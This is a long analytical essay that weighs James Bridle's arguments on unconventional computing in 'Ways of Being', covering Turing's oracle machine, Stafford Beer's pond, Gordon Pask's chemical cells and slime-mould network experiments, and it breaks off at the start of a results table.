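# James Bridle on unconventional computing and cybernetics in Ways of Being

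## Bridle's case against the standard computer

James Bridle, born in 1980, is a British writer and artist who uses the pronoun "they" and holds a master's degree in computer science and cognitive science. Their earlier book *New Dark Age* (2018) was a mostly gloomy account of networks too large for anyone to understand. *Ways of Being* (2022) is about the intelligence of animals, plants and machines, and part of it concerns computers. Bridle argues that nearly all computers follow a single design from the 1930s, and that today's AI has inherited its limits. They look for alternatives in cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in animals, machines and organisations, and in unconventional computing, research on computing with materials other than standard digital electronics. Their examples include a pond, a set of chemical cells, slime moulds, crabs and a model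 of the British economy that runs on water.

The sixth chapter, "Non-Binary Machines", makes the case against the standard computer, starting from tools in general. People build a tool to fit one idea of the world, and the tool then makes other ideas hard to hold. In *Rethinking intelligence*, an extract from the book's introduction, Bridle quotes the old line that we shape our tools and then our tools shape us. Their main example is the computer. In *An Ecological Technology*, an interview for Emergence Magazine, Bridle told Emmanuel Vaughan-Lee that "99.9999 percent" of computers, from phones and laptops to cash machines and supercomputers, follow the plan Alan Turing laid down. Because one kind of machine is everywhere, Bridle argues, people start to think the way it works, and computers have by now "defined what is thinkable".

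In Green Dreamer's *‘Artificial’ intelligence and lies of a computerizable world*, a podcast recorded in early 2023, Bridle traces a mistaken view of the world to the success of early computers. These machines were so good at certain mathematical problems that people assumed computers would be good at every problem. Managers, politicians and stock traders then began to treat the world itself as a similar mechanism that a computer could capture and simulate. Bridle still calls computers "powerful tools" and would gladly use them to work out the safe load for a bridge.

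Many computer scientists would dispute that this is a mistake. Lance Fortnow, who studies the limits of efficient computation, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Computation Is All Around Us* (2024) that posting a letter is a computation, because a series of operations carries the letter to its address. Fortnow uses "computation" so broadly that the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Bridle could accept that posting a letter involves a series of operations and still deny that this description captures what matters about a letter.

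The causal claim looks weaker. On the same podcast, Bridle traces the belief in a fully knowable world to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, long before anyone built a computer, so the computer can at most have entrenched an existing habit of thought. That would be enough for Bridle's purpose, since a different machine might then loosen the habit. But Bridle offers only illustrations as evidence that the computer did entrench it, and these are unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that laptops changed anyone's picture of the universe.

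### Corporate AI and the three conditions

"Corporate AI" has two senses in Bridle's work. In *Rethinking intelligence* it means the corporation itself. When people ask when "real" AI will arrive, Bridle likes to reply that it is already here, because a corporation has goals, ways of sensing and acting on the world, its own resources and legal standing, with profit as its pleasure and lawsuits as its pain. Elsewhere it means the software that corporations build "in their own image", which Bridle described to Vaughan-Lee as combative, acquisitive, extractive and profit-seeking. Bridle told Green Dreamer that an AI raised in the "hothouse" of a large capitalist company will see the world through that company's eyes.

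Taken literally, the inference from owner to product fails, because a greedy firm can sell a harmless calculator. But a company does shape its product in ordinary ways, by picking the training data, the score that the system learns to raise, and the customers. Bridle has good grounds for saying that data from an unjust past carries its biases into the present. The argument is weaker against the executives who warn that AI may destroy humanity, who Bridle says can only imagine other minds "as dominating as they are". That may be true of them, but a warning can come from a bad motive and still be correct.

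Bridle thinks better machines would be decentralised, non-binary and unknowing. They call for decentralisation because large companies and states own the important systems and keep the knowledge of how they work to themselves, so everyone else can do only what the systems permit. Bridle wants to spread the tools and the education needed to use them. Bridle's models are open-source software, whose code anyone may read, and the early web, where a reader could open the source of any page and learn from it.

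"Non-binary" means not confined to either/or categories. Bridle holds that requiring everything to have a role in a binary scheme turns the relations between things into hierarchies. Bridle applies this to gender and sexuality, and also to species, whose boundaries have blurred as biologists find genes passing between organisms other than from parent to offspring. The argument relies on two meanings of "binary", either/or categories and storage in bits. A computer that stores everything in bits can still handle more than two categories. Eight bits distinguish 256 values, and a form offers only two genders because somebody designed it that way. It is a separate question what is lost when a machine converts a continuous quantity into digits.

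Unknowing is the hardest of the conditions to define. Bridle uses the word for a refusal to treat knowledge as a means of control, which they say is "not the same as ignorance". They have in mind both empires that overruled other cultures with a Western view of them and a science that destroys living things by taking them apart to understand them. An unknowing machine would act in the world without treating its picture of the world as complete. Bridle still wants people to know more about their machines, but wants the machines to rely on fewer assumptions about the "more-than-human world", a phrase from the ecologist and philosopher David Abram for the living world of which humans are one part.

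### Turing's two machines

Turing introduced the standard model in "On Computable Numbers" (1936), where he tried to define exactly what it means to calculate by rule. The machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

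Turing's first example machine has four states and starts on a blank tape. In state *b* it prints 0, moves right and enters *c*. In *c* it moves right and enters *e*. In *e* it prints 1, moves right and enters *f*, and in *f* it moves right and returns to *b*. The machine therefore prints 0 1 0 1 for ever, on alternate squares.

Turing called this an automatic machine, or a-machine, because the state and the symbol completely determine each step. In the same paper he mentioned a choice machine, or c-machine, which halts at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. He set it aside, and explained in a footnote that this loses nothing when the task is to prove theorems, because an a-machine can work through every possible sequence of choices in turn.

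The universal machine is an a-machine that can read the table of any other from its tape and imitate it, which is why a single computer can run any program. Every ordinary digital computer is equivalent to a Turing machine with limited memory. Bridle calls this "one type of machine", which makes it sound like one design among many. But the logician Alonzo Church reached the same class of calculable functions in 1936 by a different route. Turing's model defines what step-by-step rules can calculate, but doesn't specify what the machine is made of.

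The paper also proves a limit on what Turing machines can do, which is needed to understand the oracle. No Turing machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. Suppose one could. Then another machine could go through all possible tables in order, keep those that print for ever, and print as its own *n*th digit the opposite of the *n*th digit of the *n*th machine on the list. This new machine would also print for ever, so it would be on the list, say in place *k*. Its *k*th digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

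Turing introduced the oracle three years later, in "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals" (1939), the published form of his doctoral thesis. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Turing studied what happens when one keeps extending such a system. He defined a class of "number-theoretic" problems, each of which asks whether some simple computable function *f*(*n*) equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers *n*. The question of whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart takes this form if *f*(*n*) is 0 when *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime, and 1 otherwise. Turing showed that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the primes, also fits the form. So does the undecidable question of 1936, if *f*(*n*) is 0 whenever the machine prints a digit at step *n*. A Turing machine may settle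 any single problem of this class by finding a proof, but it cannot settle all of them.

Turing then imagined "a kind of oracle" that could settle them all, and declined to describe it further "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". An oracle machine, or o-machine, has a table of rules like any other machine, plus one special state. When the machine enters that state, the oracle answers the yes-or-no question written on the tape, and the answer determines which of two further states the machine enters next. Turing used the same argument as before to show that no o-machine can decide which o-machines print for ever, so some problems are beyond even this oracle.

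### Is the oracle the world?

Bridle reads Turing's 1939 passage as a lost alternative to the standard computer. In the interview with Vaughan-Lee, Bridle describes the a-machine as a closed box that steps through its instructions, and the o-machine as a computer that listens to something outside itself. In the book, Bridle concludes that "the oracle is the world". Bridle also attributes to Turing the remark that the oracle *machine* cannot be a machine, and admires the paradox. Turing's remark was only about the oracle. The o-machine is a machine with a table of rules, so there is no paradox.

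Bridle's "classic" example is ERNIE, the lottery computer that drew the winning numbers for Britain's premium bonds. Tommy Flowers and Harry Fensom designed it at the Post Office Research Station, where the same team had worked on the wartime Colossus code-breaking machines. In *A State of Sin* (2018), an essay on their website, Bridle explains why randomness matters to them. Whatever a computer can compute is "by definition, not random", so a computer that needs random numbers must get them from somewhere else. ERNIE got them from electrical noise in gas-filled tubes. Radio waves and cosmic particles disturb the current in such a tube, so for Bridle the machine was "listening to the universe". Bridle later built eight small robots that draw random numbers from breezes, sound, humidity and the hum of the power grid.

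This account of Turing's oracle is wrong, because the oracle must always answer correctly, even on questions that no Turing machine can decide in general. If a neon tube replaced the oracle, the o-machine would write down its question, enter the special state and receive a random yes or no. The answer would be correct half the time, and the program could not tell when. Turing also treated randomness as a separate topic. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he discussed a digital computer "with a random element" without mentioning oracles. The abstract of *Energetic circuits of non binary machines* makes the same error as Bridle, describing the oracle's decisions as random.

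Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in "Computability by Probabilistic Machines" (1956) that tossing a fair coin does not enlarge the set of questions that machines can decide. If a coin-tossing machine answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability above one half, a Turing machine can find the same answers without the coin. It follows all 2^*k* possible sequences of *k* tosses, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and calculates the shares that have led to "yes" and to "no". As soon as one share passes one half, it gives that answer. This method always works, though it may be terribly slow.

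Two qualifications partly support Bridle. First, *A State of Sin* is right that true randomness has to come from outside the program, because a fair coin tossed for ever will, with probability one, produce a sequence that no Turing machine could print. Second, the theorem assumes that the coin's chance of heads is a computable number. If it were not, a machine could estimate that number ever more closely from the tosses and so calculate something no Turing machine can. Such a coin might exist, but nobody has found one, and no finite run of tosses could prove that a coin was of that kind.

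Much the same is true of sensors. By any given moment, a thermometer or a camera has delivered a finite string of digits, which an ordinary Turing machine could have had on its tape from the start. Bridle's essay also mentions that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, uses random numbers from a lava lamp to secure internet traffic. If a neon tube makes a computer an oracle machine, so does a lava lamp. Oracle machines would then be all over the internet, and the figure of 99.9999 per cent could not be right.

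Bridle also told Vaughan-Lee that Turing's alternative vision "was almost never followed up". Mathematicians did follow it up at length, though engineers did not, since nobody knows how to build an oracle. In 1944 Emil Post used the idea to compare unsolvable problems, counting one as no harder than another if a machine with an oracle for the second can solve the first. This grew into a theory of degrees of unsolvability. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay applied oracles to the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They found one oracle that makes the answer yes and another that makes it no, which showed that a large family of proof methods could never settle the question. Researchers in the field have used oracles routinely ever since.

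Bridle would probably reply that the mathematics was never the point. They want a picture of a machine that lets its surroundings change what it does, in ways its designer did not lay down, and Turing's machine pausing for its oracle is a good picture of that. Other artists have found it useful too. Eleonora Oreggia uses Turing's sentence about the oracle as the epigraph to *Towards the Oracle Machine* (2013), a thesis on decision-making in live audiovisual performance. On this reading, the neon tube illustrates an attitude, and the 1956 theorem does not refute it. But Bridle can then no longer claim Turing's authority, because Turing described a way to rank impossible problems, not the entirely different form of computation that Bridle says he "suggested". The picture is also loose enough to fit a thermostat, so the case for open machines has to rest on what particular ones have done, such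 as Stafford Beer's pond.

### Intelligence, reviewers and later views

In a 2022 talk in Hamburg, Bridle contrasted the oracle with an automatic machine that "can never be intelligent", according to NEXT's *Liveblog* (2022), which carries a warning about its own errors. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct by computer in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Claude and the proof checker both run on automatic machines, so Bridle's claim holds only if proving such a theorem takes no intelligence.

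It may not be quite Bridle's view, since they told Vaughan-Lee that deep-learning systems were "clearly doing intelligence things in quite narrow domains". Much of Bridle's case does not depend on it. A system that proves theorems can still concentrate power in the company that owns it, use a lot of electricity and baffle the people who depend on it, who may also mistake its model of the world for the world itself.

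Reviewers liked the book but mostly did not discuss its computer science. The newspaper reviews that Bridle chose to quote on their website are favorable, and Pircher (2024), in *Rezension*, a review for an Austrian media-education journal, welcomes the book as an invitation to a lasting change of perspective. In the most searching review, The Nation's *James Bridle's Dream of a Cybernetic Forest*, the reviewer finds little new information in the book but admires the synthesis. The review does not mention Turing's oracle, but it singles out the water-driven machines as technology that anyone can understand. The reviewer also thinks the book "lacks skepticism" and warns that embedding computers at every level of nature may turn the living world into one more instrument, which is the attitude Bridle set out to oppose.

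Bridle has since become less enthusiastic about AI itself. In 2022, in proto.life's *James Bridle on Their Book “Ways of Being”*, they called it "a wholly different way" of doing intelligence. They were hopeful that if there are two ways, there may be endlessly many, and that people might learn to notice those of plants and animals. Before a talk in Brussels in April 2026, they told Joline Vermeulen, in *The threat isn’t AI itself, but the way it’s being implemented*, that today's AI is "just statistics, mathematics" and not the same kind of intelligence that plants, animals or humans have. The two statements are in tension, because if AI is only complicated software, it is poor evidence that intelligence comes in many forms.

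Bridle's political complaint has hardly changed. Bridle told Vermeulen that the danger lies in how companies use AI, which adds to the money and power of an ever-smaller group. Peter Bauman (2026), in *Questioning Machine Intelligence*, a podcast from the same month, summarises the current effects of AI, as Bridle sees them, as consolidation of power, environmental destruction and a spreading "ontological crisis". Bridle still recommended one use of machine learning to Vermeulen. Researchers in Italian earthquake zones attached sensors to goats and sheep, found that the animals became agitated before earthquakes, and used ordinary digital software to pick out the pattern.

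## Stafford Beer's pond and Gordon Pask's chemical ear

Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management scientist, wanted a pond to manage a steelworks. He ran a research group of more than seventy people at United Steel in Sheffield, and in the late 1950s he began looking for living things that could make a company's decisions. His friend Gordon Pask (1928–1996), an inventor of teaching machines, tried to grow a similar controller from iron threads in a dish. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of British cybernetics, Andrew Pickering traces both projects to a machine the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948.

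### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. The position of each magnet set an electric current, which pushed on the magnets of all four units. As long as a magnet stayed near the middle, its unit kept the same setting. When the magnet strayed too far, a switch stepped to the next of 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the others. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers, so a new setting worked only by chance. The switch kept stepping until the magnet stayed in range.

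Ashby called this ultrastability. A thermostat with reversed wiring will heat a hot room, but an ultrastable machine changes its own connections until its corrections work again. Ashby could reverse a connection, or tie two magnets together with a rod, and the homeostat would search for a new arrangement that worked, without any representation of what had gone wrong. In The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, an interview from July 2022, Pickering contrasts the homeostat with a conventional robot, which forms a representation of the world and uses it to plan its actions.

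Blind search gets slow as a machine grows. The homeostat's four switches, with 25 settings each, gave 390,625 combinations, and enough of these worked for it to find one. But suppose a machine has a hundred parts, each with an even chance of landing on a good setting at every step. If all hundred have to be right at once, the search takes about 2^100 steps on average, which at one step a second is far longer than the age of the universe. If each part can keep a good setting while the others keep searching, the average is about eight steps. Ashby made this kind of calculation himself. Beer and Pask hoped to avoid the problem by using things in nature that already adapt.

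Beer also needed the idea of two homeostats wired together, so that each is part of the other's surroundings. When one goes out of range it resets, which may push the other out of range and make it reset too. Pickering calls this reciprocal vetoing, because each machine can reject an arrangement but not impose one. The resetting stops only when both are in range. Beer hoped a company and its market could settle down together this way.

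### The cybernetic factory

Beer presented his plan in June 1960 at a University of Illinois symposium on self-organisation. The "automatic factory" was attracting great interest at the time, especially in America. In such a factory, machines would control other machines and move materials between them without any workers. Beer compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog whose nervous system a surgeon has disconnected from the higher parts of its brain. The factory would still have reflexes, but it would not survive a radical change in the market.

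In Beer's cybernetic factory, a T-machine would serve as the senses, taking in figures on stocks, orders, supplies and money and finding patterns in them. A V-machine would turn decisions into instructions to order materials or start a production run. The U-machine, the factory's brain, would sit between them. It would work like a homeostat, changing the link between what came in and what went out until the company and its market were both in an acceptable state.

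Beer tried the plan at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a United Steel plant that made steel rods. His researchers collected 19 kinds of figures, from tons bought to tons requested, and combined them into 12 measures, six mainly about the company and six about its surroundings. The measures all used ratios of expected to actual performance, and Beer used the same kind of ratio to correct forecasts. If a model kept predicting 100 tons and the mill kept producing 90, he could multiply the next forecast by 0.9 without knowing the cause of the shortfall. This method is a modest example of what Bridle calls unknowing, and Beer said he had used it successfully for ten years.

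Every day the 12 measures went up on boards in an operations room. But the researchers had decided how to group the figures, a job Beer meant for the T-machine, and "management itself" served as the U-machine. Beer had not yet decided whether the U-machine should keep profit or something else within limits. The work at Templeborough therefore tested a daily summary for managers but did not test whether anything could replace them. Beer told his audience that he would soon choose a material for the first real U-machine, possibly "colloid, or protein".

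### The search for a living brain

In 1956 Beer had United Steel install a Ferranti Pegasus, one of the first computers devoted to management science. But he thought that a machine designed in every detail would have too few possible responses. He relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as much variety in its states as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. A tank of living things has an enormous number of states that nobody has to design.

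Beer also thought that computers wasted effort on printing out answers. He said that one of Pask's dishes might be doing the equivalent of inverting a huge matrix for about ten cents, although nobody could read the result. He did not mind, because "What you do want is to use this answer". But a manager who cannot read the answer can judge it only by its effect on the factory, after a bad one has already done damage. Relying on unreadable answers is also hard to reconcile with Bridle's wish that people should understand the machines they depend on.

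Beer began his search in 1956 with children. He devised games in which coloured lights guided each move, and the children solved simultaneous equations without knowing it. He considered using mice, with cheese as a reward, and then rats, pigeons, bees and ants, but he built no machines with any of them and put most of his effort into smaller creatures.

Daphnia are freshwater crustaceans a few millimetres long. Beer mixed iron filings with the dead leaves in their tank, and the animals swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnet. He could then feed in a signal through electromagnets whose fields followed some quantity in the outside world. He measured the output as changes in the tank's electrical properties as the colony reacted. The experiment failed because tiny magnets accumulated in the water and broke up any emerging organisation. Jon Bird and Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and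 His Maverick Machines*, say that the animals left some filings uneaten, while Pickering told The Santiago Boys that they excreted the iron.

Beer next tried Euglena, single-celled organisms that swim towards light but turn away when it gets too strong. He kept millions of them in a tank, with a lamp as the input and a photocell to measure how much light they absorbed. In his design for a Euglena homeostat, the reading at one point would brighten or dim the lamp at another. The cultures were hard to keep, and the organisms had "a distressing tendency to lie doggo", or stay still. Attempts to isolate a livelier strain failed. Beer called the tank a "biological gas", and the comparison shows what the law of requisite variety leaves out, since an ordinary gas can't run a steelworks despite having far more possible states.

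A Dr Gilbert, who had been trying to improve the cultures, suggested using a whole ecosystem, which might be more stable than a single species. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. It held Hydra, Cyclops, Daphnia, a leech and many microorganisms, and he again used lamps and photocells. According to Bird and Di Paolo, the feedback from the tank was too ambiguous for it to control anything. In 1962 Beer wrote that he still tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night", and the work stopped soon afterwards. He later recalled that one biological computer of the 1950s had taken four hours to solve an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes.

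Bridle and Pickering give different reasons for the project's end. In Bridle's Hamburg talk, as NEXT reported it, United Steel "got bored" with Beer's work. Pickering says Beer never managed to couple the organisms to the factory. Pickering's account fits the evidence better. United Steel supported the Templeborough study, but Beer described the biological work as "very much a spare time activity", and Pickering does not know whether Beer ever asked the company to fund it. Money may still have mattered, since, as Pickering points out, a few hobbyists wouldn't have got far with the electronic computer either.

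More money might not have solved the hardest problem, which was that the pond could stay healthy even if the steelworks went bankrupt. Suppose Beer had dimmed the lamp whenever the mill lost money. He needed the pond to keep changing its output until the mill recovered, but it could have adapted to the dark instead. When Euglena are kept in the dark long enough, they lose their chlorophyll and live on organic matter. Ashby had given the homeostat a switch that kept it from settling while a magnet was out of range, and Beer never found an equivalent for pond life.

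### Pask's chemical ear

Pask's cells were easier to reward, because extra current made metal threads grow in them. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Iron came out of the solution at the more negative electrodes and formed threads along the paths where most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it then carried even more current. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve. The total current was limited, so the threads competed for it, although neighbouring threads sometimes merged.

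These cells had a simple kind of memory. When Pask changed the pattern of current, a new network slowly replaced the old one. If he then restored the first pattern, something like the first network grew back. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it returned. Pask also found that threads grew over barriers he put in their way. One night in 1956 or 1957, he and Beer cut pieces out of some threads, and each gap travelled from one electrode to the other until it closed.

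Pask then suggested a harder test: whether the cell could learn to respond to sound. They measured the electrical response at one or more electrodes and rewarded the cell with more current. This favoured any arrangement of threads that reacted to sound, without anyone specifying the arrangement. At dawn they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the traffic. Pask watched the cell and said, "It's growing an ear." In a 1959 paper, he described a network that came to respond to a 50 Hz tone and, with further training, to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Other cells learned to detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

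If it happened as described, the result was remarkable because the cell had acquired a sense that nobody designed. But the experiment is poorly documented. Beer's account of the night appeared in 2001, more than forty years later, and he could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell. Bird and Di Paolo admire the work but say they lack clear information about the experiments and know of no independent replication. Pask continued studying such cells at the University of Illinois.

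The two frequencies also match common electrical hum. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and equipment that converts it to direct current often leaves a ripple at 100 Hz. A sceptic would want to see the cell learn 70 Hz, and to compare it with a second cell that received the same extra current at random times. Unless Pask ran such checks, the cell may have been responding to hum from its own equipment.

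Later work has only partly filled the gap. Pask wrote in 1982 that R. M. Stewart had built improved versions of the cells in California. *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), the catalogue of a Vienna exhibition inspired by Pask, lists electrochemical works by the artist Richard Brown. Neither is evidence that anyone grew another ear. The nearest successors used electronics. Adrian Thompson reported in 1997 that he had used a program imitating natural selection to configure a small corner of a commercial chip. The resulting circuit could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without the timers that an engineer would normally use. Paul Layzell later tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Bird and Di Paolo think this was probably the first device since Pask's ear to form a new kind of sensor. These circuits are good evidence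 for Pask's principle that a designer can reward a result without specifying how the material produces it, though they also show that the principle doesn't depend on his iron threads.

### SAKI, the machine that sold

Pask's commercial success was SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor, a typing trainer made of ordinary valves and capacitors. It taught people to operate the key punches that put data onto cards. SAKI showed the trainee a character and lit a lamp to indicate the right key. For each character, a capacitor stored a charge that was higher the faster the trainee had answered correctly, and these charges set the difficulty. When the trainee knew a character well, SAKI allowed less time for it and dimmed the lamp. If the trainee began to make mistakes, it restored the light and the extra time.

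SAKI could bring a novice to an expert speed of 7,000 to 10,000 keystrokes an hour in four to six weeks, with two 35-minute sessions each working day. Pask said it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent. A company bought the rights in 1961 and sold or leased fifty machines, though some customers wanted them mainly as status symbols. Beer tried one and was soon hitting eight keys a second, according to Bird and Di Paolo, who suspect that he was doing only the simplest exercises. His speed was nearly three times the top expert rate, which is a reason to treat his other stories with some care.

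### Adapting without a model

Bridle told Vaughan-Lee that cybernetics understands intelligence as something "performed and done in the world", and cited Beer's ponds as an attempt to escape the constraints of digital computing. Bridle also complained that people force the world to fit the models inside their computers. These remarks suggest that a machine can adapt to the world without representing it. According to NEXT, Bridle said in the Hamburg talk that an adaptive system may need a whole ecosystem rather than a single mind, then turned from the pond to slime moulds.

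Pickering develops the idea much further. Beer divided systems into the simple, the complex and the "exceedingly complex", and gave the economy, the brain and the company as examples of the last. Nobody can fully describe such a system, and it keeps changing. In *The science of the unknowable*, a paper on Beer, Pickering finds that all of Beer's projects assume the world will keep producing surprises and that no amount of knowledge will give people mastery over it. A machine therefore needs to cope with the world, and building a model first is a detour. In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) similarly advised anyone who wanted to use a self-organising network, such as a marsh, to approach it as a natural historian would.

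Pickering asks whether Beer thought the pond was cleverer than he was, and answers that in one sense he did. The human body keeps its temperature steady in varied conditions, and a person who had to control every process involved by conscious thought would soon die. This is a good argument that adaptation does not always need an explicit model. It gives much less reason to expect that a pond could manage a steelworks, because natural selection shaped bodies to regulate themselves but never shaped ponds for that task. The homeostat is better evidence because it did adapt without a model, although Ashby chose what it had to keep within limits. SAKI is evidence on the other side, because it adapted well by storing a model of its user.

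Beer's project is also open to a political objection, because he was trying to automate the management of a steel company. He wrote that a company has to behave "very much like a living organism" and develop techniques for survival. Bridle often says that the corporation is already an artificial intelligence, and Beer's plan would have given it a brain that included no people. Managers would then be free for what Beer called "tasks of eugenics", meaning choosing which kinds of factory to create and which to make extinct. Beer fed iron filings to Daphnia so that they could work for a factory, although according to NEXT, Bridle credits him with acknowledging the intelligence of other beings.

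Pickering replies that Beer did not expect the pond to be an exact substitute for a manager. It would have had its own style of management, and people would have had to find out whether they could live with it. Yet in an essay for Metanexus, Pickering describes the human manager rewarding the pond for moves the manager approved of, until it was safe to leave the pond in charge. Under that plan, the manager decides what counts as success, and the mill's workers have no say. Beer's technique could serve aims other than a steel company's, but nothing about it favours the decentralised technology that Bridle wants.

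Beer later tried to use cybernetics for socialism. By then he had given up on organisms and gave human managers the role he had intended for the pond. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile invited him to help reorganise its nationalised industries. The resulting Project Cybersyn used telex machines to connect about four hundred enterprises to two ordinary mainframe computers in Santiago, which searched the factories' figures for signs of trouble. Beer said that the system would devolve power to the workers. Joseph Hanlon replied in New Scientist that it "vastly increases the power at the top". Pickering told The Santiago Boys that the control room was for exchanging proposals with the levels below, not for issuing orders, but he added that Chile never fully implemented the plan to give each factory a similar structure of its own. The control room was in experimental working order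 by January 1973, but the military coup that September ended the project before Beer's or Hanlon's claim could be tested.

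## Slime moulds and crabs as computers

Stafford Beer's pond animals were hard to keep, and he could make little sense of their reactions. *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould from the forest floor, is much more convenient. It eats porridge oats, and researchers read its answer to a problem from the shape it grows into. It is not a plant, an animal or a fungus. In the stage of its life that interests computing researchers, it is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and it can spread across tens of centimetres. *The Slime Mould’s Many Bodies, or Modelling Networks with Physarum polycephalum* (Dębińska, 2025) gives its speed as about one centimetre an hour.

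The cell pumps fluid back and forth through its body about once a minute. It pushes out branches towards food and pulls them back from bright light. Behind the leading edge, the body thins into a network of tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid thicken and those that carry little wither, much as Gordon Pask's iron threads competed for electric current. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues used this behaviour to solve a maze. As Adamatzky (2016) explains in *Thirty eight things to do with live slime mould*, they let the mould fill every corridor and then put food at two points. The tubes in the dead ends collapsed, and the thickest remaining tube marked the shortest, or nearly the shortest, route between the two points.

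### The Tokyo railway

For *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues gave the mould a 17-centimetre-wide map of the region around Tokyo, with food at the positions of 36 cities. They put a small piece of mould at Tokyo, and it spread over most of the land. Within 26 hours it had drawn back into a network of tubes joining the food. In some runs the researchers shone light on the areas that stood for mountains, lakes and sea to keep the mould out.

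They compared each network with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the cities. The tree makes some journeys roundabout, and breaking any link cuts it in two. The real railway was about 1.8 times as long as the tree, and the mould's networks averaged 1.75 ± 0.30 times its length over 21 runs. In both the railway and the mould's networks, the average distance between two cities was 0.85 times that in the tree. The railway was more resistant to damage. Breaking a single link would isolate part of it in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for the mould networks grown with light and 20 per cent for those grown without.

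According to NEXT's report of the Hamburg talk, Bridle said the mould took less than a day to find "the most efficient system" for getting around the city. The experiment doesn't support that. No network is simply the most efficient, because one with a shorter total length usually has longer journeys or less protection against breaks. The mould also produced a different network each time, so at most one of them could have been the best.

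An ordinary computer program did better than either the mould or the railway on one of the paper's own measures. Tero and colleagues had turned the mould's behaviour into a model in which each tube has a length *L* and a conductivity *D*, which says how easily fluid passes. The flow *Q* through a tube is *D* times the difference in pressure between its ends, divided by *L*. At each step the program picks two cities at random, pumps fluid in at one and out at the other, and calculates the flow in every tube. It then changes each conductivity at the rate

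|*Q*|^γ / (1 + |*Q*|^γ) − *D*.

The fraction thickens tubes that carry a lot of fluid, up to a limit. The −*D* term shrinks every tube, so one with no flow gradually disappears. Raising γ removes links and brings the network closer to the spanning tree, while pumping more fluid leaves more redundant links.

The researchers then divided each network's resistance to a single break by its length relative to the tree. The mould and the railway both scored about 0.5. With suitable settings, the model scored 0.7 while keeping journeys as short as in the other two networks. Tero and colleagues add that the extra length of the mould and railway networks might help when several links fail at once, which this score does not measure.

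The mould's network is still impressive because it formed without a central plan. Each tube responds only to its own flow, yet the network is comparable to a railway that people planned. This is good evidence for Bridle's view that people can learn from other organisms how to build decentralised systems. It is weaker evidence that we need a different kind of computer, since ordinary software can follow the same rule.

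Tokyo was also a favourable case. Adamatzky, a computer scientist in Bristol, compared the mould's networks with the motorways of fourteen countries and regions. Malaysia's matched best and those of the United States worst. Dębińska objects to all such experiments because the experimenters decide in advance where the destinations are, so the mould can only recreate the parts of a map that already reduce to a network. She thinks they reveal more about how readily people treat society as a cybernetic system than about slime moulds.

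### The travelling salesman

Bridle's boldest claims concern the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible tours, which is 3 for four cities, 2,520 for eight and about 60 million billion for twenty. In the Hamburg talk, according to NEXT, Bridle called the problem unsolvable because its difficulty grows exponentially, and said that slime moulds "can solve it in linear time". Doubling the number of cities would then only about double the time. NEXT's *James Bridle*, a summary of an interview from June 2022, makes the stronger claim that the moulds solve it "better than any super-computer we have yet developed". This is the site's paraphrase, so Bridle may have put it more carefully.

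Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2018) reported the linear-time result in *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism*. They put the mould in the middle of a gold-coated chip, 23.5 millimetres across, with 64 narrow lanes leading outwards. Each lane stood for one city at one position in the tour. If the mould grew into the lane for city C at position 1 and the lane for city H at position 2, the tour began at C and went on to H. Eight fully grown branches made a complete tour, with each city and each position used once.

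Left alone, the mould would have filled every lane. So every six seconds a camera photographed it, an ordinary computer measured how far it had grown into each lane, and a projector lit the lanes that the computer selected using a rule from a neural network. For each lane, the computer added up penalties from the other lanes that the mould occupied: 0.5 for a lane that repeated the same city, 0.5 for a lane that put a different city at the same position, and a small amount, proportional to the distance between the two cities, for a lane that put a different city one position earlier or later. When the total passed 0.5, the projector lit the lane and the branch in it tended to retreat.

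The distance penalty had to be small, or the light would have driven the mould out of valid tours. On the eight-city map, the two longest successive legs together added only about 0.49. A completed long tour was therefore as safe from the light as a completed short one. Distance mattered earlier, while branches were still competing, because a long leg brought a contested lane to the threshold sooner. The mould's pulsing also helped it escape poor arrangements, because a branch sometimes grew into the light or shrank in the dark.

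Zhu and colleagues built each map so that its shortest tour had length 100 and its longest 200. They counted a tour as found when the pattern of light stayed the same for more than three minutes.

| Cities | Possible tours | Successful trials | Average search time (minutes) | Average of all tours | Mould's average | Mould's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
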